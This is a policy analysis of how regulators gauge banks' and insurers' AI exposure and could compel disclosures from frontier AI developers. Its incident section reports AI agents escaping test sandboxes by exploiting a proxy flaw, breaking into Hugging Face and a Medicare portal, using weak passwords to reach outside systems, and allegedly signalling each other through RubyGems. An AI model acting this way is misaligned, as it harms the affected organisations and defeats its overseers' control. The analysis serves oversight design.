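In November 2026 the Federal Reserve added a section on data-centre borrowing to its Financial Stability Report. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* that the largest US bank holding companies had "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to the companies involved. That total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose entities (companies set up to own one project), private credit vehicles (funds that make loans) and utilities.

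Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), said the same month that data centres made up about 1.2% to 1.3% of euro zone banks' corporate exposures and that the share was growing fast. Canepa and Koranyi report her remarks in *Euro zone banks’ data centre exposure small but growing, ECB says*, and add that only 12 banks were materially exposed to private credit related to AI. The French version, *L'exposition des banques aux "data centers" est faible mais en forte croissance*, instead reports that about ten banks had significant exposure to data centres or AI-related investments, which is a broader category.

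The head of the European Banking Authority expects an AI crash to do only limited damage to EU banks. Less than 4% of their total exposure is to the whole information and communications technology sector, according to *ΕΚΤ* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two continents, because the American total includes loans to electricity companies and to large technology companies with many other businesses, while Buch's percentage covers only data centres. The figures also don't show how much any bank has lent to OpenAI or Anthropic. Direct loans to developers are probably a small part of the total, because developers have raised most of their money by selling shares. In October 2024, for example, OpenAI announced a $4 billion credit line from nine banks and raised $6.6 billion from investors.

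Much of the money invested in AI developers comes from their own suppliers, who later get it back as payment for compute. In Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'*, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr puts investments by large cloud companies and chip makers in AI developers and cloud start-ups at more than $100 billion. Barr said he was not very worried about direct losses, because debt had financed only a limited part of the boom.

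### Loans that don't name the developer

A bank can be heavily exposed to an AI developer without lending to it. Typically, a large technology company signs a long lease on an unbuilt data centre, and the builder borrows against the promised rent. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that a chip maker may also guarantee the chips' future value so that a lender will accept them as collateral.

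Lichtenberg reports that seven large technology companies have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to start. They have also made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, including contracts to pay for a service whether or not they use it, and guarantees. The Federal Reserve warns against comparing these sums directly with debt, because they are not discounted for the years before payment is due.

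A bond issuer's name may not show whose data centre the bond is paying for. In October 2025, a company called Beignet Investor LLC issued about $27 billion of bonds to pay for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. A regulator searching investors' holdings for "Meta" would not have found those bonds.

Suppose a bank has lent $500 million to a developer, $1.5 billion to the owner of a data centre whose only tenant is that developer, and $1 billion to a private credit fund with a quarter of its money in the same developer. A search of the bank's loans by borrower would show $500 million lent to the developer, but the bank's exposure is $2.25 billion when the data centre loan and a quarter of the fund loan are included.

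At least one European bank has tried to map its exposure in this way. According to The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure*, a banker there called the exercise complex because it also covered links such as the data centres' electricity suppliers.

Supervisors already have much of the loan-by-loan data this mapping requires. Large American banks give the Federal Reserve a quarterly list of their corporate loans of $1 million or more, which it uses in its annual stress test. Euro zone banks report their loans to companies individually once a borrower's total reaches €25,000. A supervisor could therefore add up the direct loans to a named developer without asking banks for new data. To include indirect loans, it would also need the names of each borrower's main tenants and guarantors, which the bank's loan file should contain.

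Banks also hold only part of the debt. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier portions. DFS can get information about one of these groups, life insurers, because they list every bond they own in their annual statements and those authorised in New York must answer its inquiries under section 308. Private credit funds have no comparable duty to DFS.

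In February 2026 the ECB was asking a small number of banks for details of their lending to data centres, according to The Business Times. By November it was considering a wider review, which might include on-site inspections of how banks forecast borrowers' cash flows, value collateral and predict defaults, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. This information is useful for assessing credit risk, but a bank could provide all of it without knowing what any AI model can do.

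### What supervisors asked about banks' own use of AI

#### A formal demand from the European Central Bank

On 7 July 2026 Buch wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. They had until 31 October to submit a plan for dealing with cyber attacks that use frontier models, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The demand went to 110 banks (InfoCom, *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους*, 2026). *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) notes that it also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley.

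The plans had to explain how each bank would protect exposed systems and critical infrastructure, and how it would control the risks from outside suppliers and the software they provide. The ECB said it would review each plan separately, then compare them to find common weaknesses. It planned no sanctions for banks that fell short, although it could use the plans to decide where to intervene.

The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up staff at the banks. It therefore put off collecting standard answers in order to get plans that are probably harder to compare. That may have been sensible in an emergency, but standard answers would tell a supervisor more about dependence on a single model than 110 separate descriptions would.

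#### Questions from American supervisors

In the autumn, the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, put questions to banks of all sizes. Some were in writing and others were verbal. The details come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and all three agencies declined to comment. According to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the agencies asked:

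- whether the bank uses models developed in China;
- whether it uses AI agents to identify, prioritise and respond to cyber threats;
- what limits it places on agents, and who monitors and approves their actions;
- whether it can trace and audit an agent's decisions;
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and how the bank would shut it down.

The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do. But a bank examiner's question is always more formal than a survey. Examiners of national banks can question officers under oath, and knowingly giving a federal agency a false answer can be a crime, even if the answer is spoken and unsworn.

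The question about Chinese models is the easiest to turn into an itemised disclosure, since a bank could list each model, its developer and what the bank uses it for. A list based on supplier contracts would be incomplete, because several Chinese developers let anyone download their models for free, and a bank that runs one on its own machines may have no contract with the developer.

#### Advice and encouragement

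Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning reasonable but preferred a less prescriptive approach based on sharing knowledge, InfoCom reports. British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery, a back-up system entirely separate from the bank's main technology. The supervisors intend to work with the industry instead of introducing new requirements, according to Khaleej Times.

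DFS also gave only advice in the advisory it issued on 21 May 2026. It urged the firms it regulates to update their risk assessments, fix software flaws faster, check code written by AI and coordinate with their most important suppliers, as Oliveri, Mulrow-Peattie and Eisenberg (2026) explain in *AI Governance Expectations on the Rise for Insurers Amid New Regulatory Activity*. The advisory imposed no new requirements, so DFS learned nothing about the firms or the models from issuing it.

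The advisory could still affect what firms report under an older rule. DFS's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, requires each firm to file a yearly statement that it materially complied or an acknowledgement that it did not. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. An officer who signs after the advisory would find it hard to claim that they had not been told about frontier models. DFS could then ask for the risk assessment that supports the filing, though federal law limits what it can demand of national banks.

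### The EU's register of technology contracts

The European Union has the fullest itemised reporting system now in operation. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Each must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor on request. Supervisors also collect the registers every year. The firms fill in standard templates, so a Spanish bank and a Finnish insurer enter the same kinds of details.

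| Part of the register | What the firm enters | What it could show about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The firm, the provider and the provider's ultimate parent, with standard identification codes | Which firms depend on the same corporate group |
| Contract | Start and end dates, notice period, yearly cost and governing law | How much the firm spends and how soon it could leave |
| Service | One of 19 types, such as cloud infrastructure or software licensing | Very little, because no type is specific to AI models |
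| Data | Where the provider stores and processes data, and how sensitive the data are | Which countries' laws may apply |
| Function | The activity that the service supports, and how quickly the firm must restore it | What would stop if the service failed |
| Subcontractors | Companies behind a service that supports a critical or important function | Sometimes the developer whose model a vendor uses |
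| Exit | How hard the provider is to replace, any exit plan and the date of the last audit | Whether the firm could switch |

National supervisors pass the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets. The authorities match the identification codes across registers to find out how many firms use each provider, how large those firms are and whether they need the provider for critical functions. They also consider how easily the firms could replace it. A provider that scores high enough receives a notice and has six weeks to object before the authorities designate it as critical.

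In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, of 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, along with IBM, SAP and the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Designation brings a provider under direct oversight without making it apply for a licence. The authorities can demand information, inspect its premises and issue recommendations. A provider that refuses to supply information can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, so it has a strong reason to answer even if it has no licence to lose. Because the oversight concerns the risks that the provider's services create for financial firms, it suits questions about how Google would recover from an outage. It is a weak basis for asking what information Google's latest model can give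 users about biological weapons.

#### What the register misses

The authorities rely on automated checks of the DORA register, which firms do not have to submit under oath. In a 2024 trial with more than 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers analysed passed all 116 checks. About half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors may have been easy to correct. Most were presumably honest mistakes, which an oath would probably not have caught.

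The templates were not designed to track AI models. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the register may show only a Microsoft contract for software or a cloud platform, and the entry could be identical to one for the bank's email. Firms also have to list subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions. If a bank decides that its customer chatbot doesn't support such a function, the register can list the company that sold the chatbot but not the developer of the model.

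Supervisors have asked euro zone banks to map how they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way, according to an unnamed source cited in Khaleej Times. The source said that significant gaps remained at some firms. Adding the model's name, its developer and the date of the last change of model to the DORA templates would make the mapping repeatable. Firms would have to get some of this information from their vendors, and the entries would go out of date quickly.

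Such a map is needed because incidents could spread quickly through common technology providers and shared software. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, gave this warning in July, as CNA reported in *ECB tells banks to draw up plans against AI attacks*. The problem resembles accumulation in insurance, where one event can trigger many claims at once, except that here the banks would lose their systems at the same time.

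### British powers over firms outside banking

Britain also lets its financial regulators oversee technology companies, but ministers decide which ones. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Under rules that took effect in January 2025, a designated supplier must assess its own resilience every year, report serious incidents and answer the regulators' questions. By January 2026 the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to act. British regulators had also proposed a register of firms' material contracts with suppliers, which would be narrower than the EU's because that covers every technology contract.

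The Bank of England has another power that does not depend on designation. Section 165A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets its supervisory arm, the PRA, demand information that is or might be relevant to financial stability. The PRA can use this power on some firms it does not normally supervise, including managers of certain investment funds and companies that provide services to authorised firms.

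An AI developer that sells a model to a British bank arguably provides such a service. The PRA could then ask it about more than that contract, because the test is whether the information matters to financial stability. A question about whether an unreleased model can break into payment systems would have a decent chance of meeting that test, but one about biological weapons would be much harder to justify.

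The PRA must normally warn the company, give reasons and let it respond before making the demand, but it can skip these steps in urgent cases. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Bank of England does not appear to have used the power on an AI developer, so nobody has tested this reading. Enforcing a demand against a company with no presence in Britain would raise separate problems.

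### American examiners and cloud providers

Since 1962, US federal bank regulators have been able to examine companies that banks pay to perform certain services. Under the Bank Service Company Act, they can examine this work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of the contract being signed or the work starting, whichever comes first. Banks file these notices one contract at a time, and the notices do not form a standard national register like the EU's.

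The act lists services such as processing cheques and preparing statements, then adds "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Hosting a bank's accounts clearly fits that description, and an AI model that assesses loan applications probably does too. An agent that searches the bank's network for intruders is a less certain case.

In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia to review the company's cloud business. Amazon let them read documents on its laptops but would not let them take anything away. A legal right to examine a company is evidently less effective when the company has little experience of examiners and no banking licence to lose.

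The act covers only the work that the supplier does for banks, a limit similar to the one that the word "its" creates in section 308. An examiner could ask how Amazon protects a bank's data, but the act would not obviously allow the examiner to ask which AI developer had reserved 30,000 chips in the next building.

### What a bank might know about a dangerous model

A lender mainly wants to know whether a developer will repay it. It will study the developer's revenue, costs, largest customers and need for new funding, and the loan agreement will usually require the developer to report major lawsuits. The lender can learn all this without testing the model. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software may make its developer more dangerous, but it may also attract many customers and so make the developer more likely to repay.

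Loans secured on chips are more informative. The cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with Nvidia's H100 chips as collateral, and lenders in such deals need to know which chips they could seize. A regulator could compare the lenders' lists of these chips with a cloud provider's account of its capacity. But most of CoreWeave's lenders were investment firms, which a bank supervisor can't question as readily as a bank.

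Banks have still influenced the American government's view of one developer hazard. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Financial institutions had warned that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems, vulnerable. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that these warnings prompted Bessent to become more active in AI policy. He later helped shape an executive order that set up a voluntary review process for advanced models.

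That happened through private conversations, without any sworn or itemised disclosure. The banks were experts on what an attack could damage, but the concern about the model's abilities came largely from what Anthropic had shown and said. Banks are much less useful on hazards that do not threaten them directly.

A bank that runs a frontier model against its own software can produce first-hand evidence of how well the model finds flaws. Khaleej Times reports that British and American supervisors are encouraging banks to do this so that they can find and fix flaws sooner. A supervisor could ask each bank how many previously unknown flaws the model found, how serious they were and how long the bank took to repair them. Answers from twenty banks would provide a rough but independent measure of this dangerous ability. If the answers leaked, they would also help attackers, so the supervisor would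 do better to collect counts than descriptions of the flaws.

The supervisor could collect this evidence only if the developer had given the banks access to its model. In July, when the ECB demanded that euro zone banks plan their defences against Mythos, CNA reported that restrictions on the model excluded those banks. The ECB could require the plans, but the banks could not have tested what the model would find in their systems.

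## The case for asking AI developers directly

The developer is the only company that can answer most questions about developer hazard first-hand. It decides which dangerous abilities to test for, runs the tests and keeps logs of what its models do. For example, Anthropic had already tested how well Mythos could hack while euro zone banks had no access to it.

Many important models also never reach a customer who could report on them. Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that developers often run models internally that are more advanced than their public products, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

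A duty on the developer applies whether or not the developer has bought insurance, borrowed money or rented its machines. DFS could also send the developer one letter, whereas learning about the same model through insurers might mean questioning fifty companies and collecting details of customers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The developer has seen the results of its own safety tests, which an insurer may not have, and it can fix any problem that DFS's questions reveal.

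New York's legislature reasoned similarly in the State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The legislature found that some developers were not volunteering consistent and sufficient information, and concluded that the government needs mandatory, standardised disclosures from the developers themselves.

The main objections to asking developers directly are that a developer often has the most to lose from a candid answer, and that it can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. The incidents of 2026 give some support to both.

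### What New York will require

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless federal challenges to state AI laws delay or block it. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office inside DFS, will administer it. DIGIT opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

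The act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, wherever the company is based. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The main duties are:

- **Registration.** A large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years.
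- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.
- **Risk summaries.** Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
- **Publications.** A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, and large developers must include the results of their risk assessments.

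If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

Registration is a little like a licence, because a large developer may not legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the act does not expressly let DIGIT refuse or revoke a registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the statement's required contents, which are mostly names, addresses, owners and contacts. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more, so a developer that goes public might have nobody to name.

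The quarterly summaries are more useful for learning about developer hazard, since they concern models that may never be released. National Law Review reports that, under DFS guidance, they are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. But developers only have to summarize "any assessment", so a filing's value depends on how carefully the developer assessed its models.

#### What counts as an incident

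An event is a critical safety incident under the act only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

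A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An AI agent that breaks into a company and copies its files may therefore not fit any of the four descriptions.

#### What a false answer costs

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include missing filings, unreported incidents and materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalties were originally ten times as high, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. DIGIT can separately fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information in its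 statement.

The attorney general's penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but earns little revenue could train a frontier model. It would have to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

The act also does not require an oath. DIGIT can prescribe the form of the disclosure statement and adopt further reporting rules, so it could perhaps require a named officer to affirm the answers. Unless it does, the company risks a financial penalty for a false filing, but no officer risks a perjury charge.

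### How other direct duties compare

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them 15 days to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers. It protects whistleblowers too, which could matter more than the deadline if an employee knows that a filing is false. From the start of 2027, Illinois's SB 315 will impose similar duties and require independent audits of compliance. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, but a developer that promised weak tests could still pass.

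The European Commission can request information from AI developers without waiting for an incident or a quarterly deadline. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets it ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its technical and safety documents, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office used that power the same month.

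Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the August requests into two groups. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how the developers monitor their models' use. The second went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, which have little to do with dangerous abilities.

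The recipients may not have had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding and says that a model provider can be fined for ignoring one. But the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company may decline a simple request but can be fined if it answers and misleads the Commission. It is less clear whether a model provider may also decline.

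The maximum fine is much larger than New York's. It is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

| Law | Who must answer | When | Maximum penalty | Is the answer sworn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Within 72 hours of recognising an incident; every quarter; on registration | $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Not unless DIGIT adds a requirement |
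| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold | Within 15 days for incidents | Close to New York's | Apparently not |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | When the Commission asks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No, but misleading answers can bring a fine |
| New York's section 308 | Authorised insurers and a few other licensed firms | When DFS asks | Usually $1,000 per wilful offence | If the superintendent requires it |

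The AI Act has a serious gap for unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, as the lawyer Zhang Ying notes in a commentary on Huxiu (2026). Many legal experts therefore doubt that the act covers incidents during a developer's internal tests. A Commission official told Euronews that the act could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. New York's quarterly summaries avoid this problem because they specifically cover internal use.

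### Who knew first in 2026

If developers always noticed incidents first and reported them promptly, regulators would have little reason to ask anyone else. Several incidents in 2026 provide a rough test of whether developers do this.

#### Hugging Face

On 9 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx reports that an agent found a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, the program the test machines used to fetch software packages, and exploited the flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

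Hugging Face, the victim, recognised the attack before OpenAI, the developer, did. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own records. But OpenAI had the evidence linking those actions to its models, and would have found it from the start if anyone had looked.

A 72-hour deadline would not have helped much. The 72 hours start only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has happened, so OpenAI could have waited until 23 July, a week after the attack became public. It might not have had to report at all, because nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. DIGIT could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but it would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

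Zhang relays an unverified claim by safety experts that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communication between agents during tests in May and let the training continue. If it is true, OpenAI had a warning two months before any outsider could have known. But under New York's quarterly schedule, a risk assessment from May would not have been due until 30 July, three weeks after the attack began.

#### Anthropic and Medicare

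After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The models used weak passwords and connections that did not require a login. Anthropic disclosed the cases at the end of July, although the tests went back to April. There is no sign that any of the three organisations had traced the access to Anthropic before then. The cases are good evidence for asking developers, because only Anthropic had the logs that connected them. They also suggest that a developer may not search its logs until something prompts it to.

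A different problem is that a developer may know about an incident but report it late. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) tracks incidents including one in which an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly told the Australian government weeks after learning of it. A short reporting deadline would directly address this delay, as long as the law's definition of an incident covers the event. The RAISE Act's definition probably wouldn't, since no death or injury appears to have resulted.

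Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission's AI Office also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had published were insufficient, and then questioned both companies about the summer's incidents.

### Would an intermediary have known sooner?

Hugging Face was an outsider, but it was a victim of the attack, not a firm that insured, financed or hosted OpenAI. Its early discovery is therefore weak support for asking intermediaries. No intermediary is publicly known to have noticed any of these incidents first.

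OpenAI's insurers could hardly have known about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI did, because they rely on OpenAI to notify them. Hugging Face's insurer, if it had one, might have heard before 16 July, since cyber policies usually require prompt notice. But that notice would have reported an intruder without identifying it as an escaped AI agent.

The Medicare case is more promising. OpenAI already knew about the access, so if it had a policy that might cover the consequences, it had a reason to notify the insurer quickly. The insurer might then have known weeks before the Australian government. But a regulator would have benefited only if it had happened to ask the insurer during those weeks or had already ordered insurers to forward such notices.

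A bank would probably have learned nothing from either incident until the cost affected OpenAI's ability to repay a loan.

If a cloud provider hosted the tests, it might have recorded the agents' connections to outside systems, but it would have had no obvious reason to suspect them. Developers' machines download software all the time, and the agents reached the internet through a program meant for such downloads. To see a problem, the provider would have needed to know that OpenAI intended to isolate those machines. It might have found out sooner through a complaint, because a company under attack often traces the traffic to a cloud provider and asks it to intervene. A regulator could ask providers for a list of such complaints about named developers.

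Other platforms may also have had traces of the agents' activity. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the agents had allegedly used RubyGems, a site for sharing software packages, to communicate before the break-in. Regulators looking for the earliest outside evidence of an escaped agent may do better to encourage reports from victims and platforms than to question insurers. New York will accept incident reports from the public, so a company in Hugging Face's position could file one there.

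### Comparing developers' reports with insurers' records

Even an intermediary that learns of an incident after the developer does may have records showing that the developer's report was false or late. DFS is unusually well placed to look for such reports, because it supervises insurers and houses DIGIT, which will receive the developers' filings. WRFA reports that DFS staff with experience in technology and cybersecurity were working on the RAISE Act before DIGIT's own staff arrived.

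Suppose a hospital tells a developer on 3 March that an AI agent escaped its controls, changed a drug order and injured a patient. The developer notifies its insurer on 5 March but does not report the incident to DIGIT until 25 March. From that report alone, DIGIT might accept that the developer had only just worked out what happened. If DFS had also asked the insurer for its incident notices, it would see that the developer had described the injury 20 days earlier, and could ask why the 72-hour reporting period had not started then.

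Other mismatches are harder to interpret. If an incident appears only in the insurer's records, the developer may have failed to report it, but more often the incident will be too minor to meet the act's definition. If it appears only in DIGIT's, the developer may have hidden it from the insurer, or the policy may simply exclude AI losses. A mismatch is a reason to ask more questions, but it does not prove that anyone lied.

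#### Is the comparison legal?

The RAISE Act seems to allow DIGIT to share incident reports and risk summaries with insurance supervisors, though it doesn't mention insurance. DIGIT reports to the superintendent, who also runs insurance supervision. The act lets DIGIT pass these documents to other government bodies at its discretion, and doesn't say that they may be used only to enforce the act. It would be odd if DIGIT could send an incident report to another agency but not to colleagues in its own department.

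DIGIT has to guard the quarterly summaries more closely, by taking reasonable precautions to limit access to "personnel authorized to know the information". DFS would presumably have to authorise particular insurance examiners to see them, and a developer could object that the legislature meant only AI safety staff.

DFS could probably show insurers' replies to DIGIT in turn. Section 308 does not forbid this, though DFS's questions to insurers would still have to stay within that section's limits. The developers' filings would be better protected than the insurers' replies, because the RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's Freedom of Information Law.

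Nobody appears to have proposed this comparison, so it is an inference from the two statutes. In the closest published proposal, Narayan suggests that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. California and New York could then compare what the same developer had told each of them, but this sharing would not include insurers' records.

#### How much it would catch

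There might be very few useful matches. A frontier developer may insure itself or buy cover from insurers that section 308 does not reach, and few incidents are likely to meet the RAISE Act's narrow definition. Developers might also write vaguer notices once they knew DFS was reading them, although they could lose their cover if a notice is too vague.

DIGIT could make the comparison more productive by using its power to adopt reporting rules. For example, it could require large developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to another organisation's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Medicare incidents would all have qualified. The state would probably learn more about developer hazard from these reports than from any question to insurers, and DFS would have many more reports to compare with insurers' notices.

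### Other checks on a developer's answers

The best way to check what a model can do is to test it. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on providers' statements, etailment reports. In a similar but smaller plan in New York, a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to Infobae.

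Testing is also limited, because a government can test only the models it knows about and can access, and a good result does not rule out an incident that has already happened. Employees can report some of what testing misses. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's models.

The case for asking insurers and lenders is stronger when the question is about money. A developer can list its own insurance policies and loans, but it doesn't know how much its customers' insurers would have to pay if its model failed. It also only partly knows who depends on its models. OpenAI could list the banks that buy its models directly, but might not know about a bank that uses one through another company's software.

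| Meaning of "AI exposure" | Who knows most | Who could expose a false answer | Main weakness of that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exposure | Each insurer, lender or investor, for its own contracts | The developer, from its list of policies and loans; reinsurers | Silent cover may appear on nobody's list |
| Dependence | The firm that uses the model | The developer, cloud provider or software vendor, from its customer records | Each supplier sees only its own customers, and vendors can change models |
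| Developer hazard | The developer | Government testers, auditors, employees and victims; insurers for some incidents; cloud providers for the amount of compute | Outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists |

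## How far a regulator may ask and what customers may keep private

The incident notices a developer sends its insurer could show DFS that the developer had reported an incident late. But the developer would have written those notices to get a claim paid, and might never learn that DFS had read them. There is a serious case against using private firms as informants at all, however useful their records are.

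A regulator can use cloud providers, insurers and banks to get around limits on what it may ask developers directly. New York's legislature chose to make developers report only incidents that fit one of four narrow descriptions. If DFS ordered insurers to hand over every notice of an AI incident, it would learn about many events that developers do not have to report.

When a regulator writes to an insurer for information about a developer that the insurer covers, the insurer decides whether to contest the request and signs the reply. The developer has no say, although it may have more to lose. In *SEC v. Jerry T. O'Brien* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) need not tell the target of an investigation when it subpoenas records about the target from someone else.

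Intermediaries sometimes resist on their customers' behalf. After a robbery in Virginia in 2019, police used a warrant to find out from Google which phones had been nearby. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) recounts that police first sought more data on all 19 phones identified and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Police do not license Google, however, and an insurer that needs DFS to approve its rates has less reason to argue for a customer.

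Finally, a regulator can use its power over a licence for purposes that have little to do with the licence. An insurer that receives pointed questions about one customer may conclude that the regulator wants it to drop that customer. The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused DFS of this kind of pressure in a case that reached the Supreme Court.

The best reply to these objections is that regulators can't do their ordinary work without asking about customers. DFS, for example, can't judge whether an insurer will be able to pay its claims without knowing what it has insured. But this justifies questions about a customer only as far as the answers bear on the insurer's own business, which is roughly the limit American law sets too.

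### What makes a demand lawful

Two Supreme Court cases set the basic test. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department had subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to find out whether federal wage law covered the publishers and whether they had broken it. The publishers argued that the government needed probable cause first. The court ruled that it was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation, the documents were relevant to it, and the subpoena did not ask for too much.

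*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) is closer to a sworn disclosure demand, because it concerned written reports rather than existing documents. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices, and later told them to file special reports showing how they were complying. The court upheld the demand and said that such a demand is lawful if it meets three conditions:

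- the agency has authority to make the inquiry;
- the demand is not too indefinite;
- the information is reasonably relevant.

The agency can investigate without suspecting anyone, just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law. But the court added that an investigation could be so sweeping and so unrelated to the agency's proper business that it exceeded the agency's power. New York's courts apply a similar test to subpoenas from state agencies and also expect the agency to show some basis for investigating.

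The test is lenient and agencies usually pass it, but it still distinguishes between two questions DFS might want to send an insurer under section 308.

| Condition | "List your policies covering harm by frontier models" | "State which safety tests your policyholder ran" |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong, because each policy is one of the insurer's own transactions | Doubtful, because the developer ran the tests and the insurer may have had no part in them |
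| Definiteness | Easy to repair by defining "frontier model" and saying how to treat policies that don't mention AI | Poor, because a developer may run thousands of tests and people disagree about which ones concern safety |
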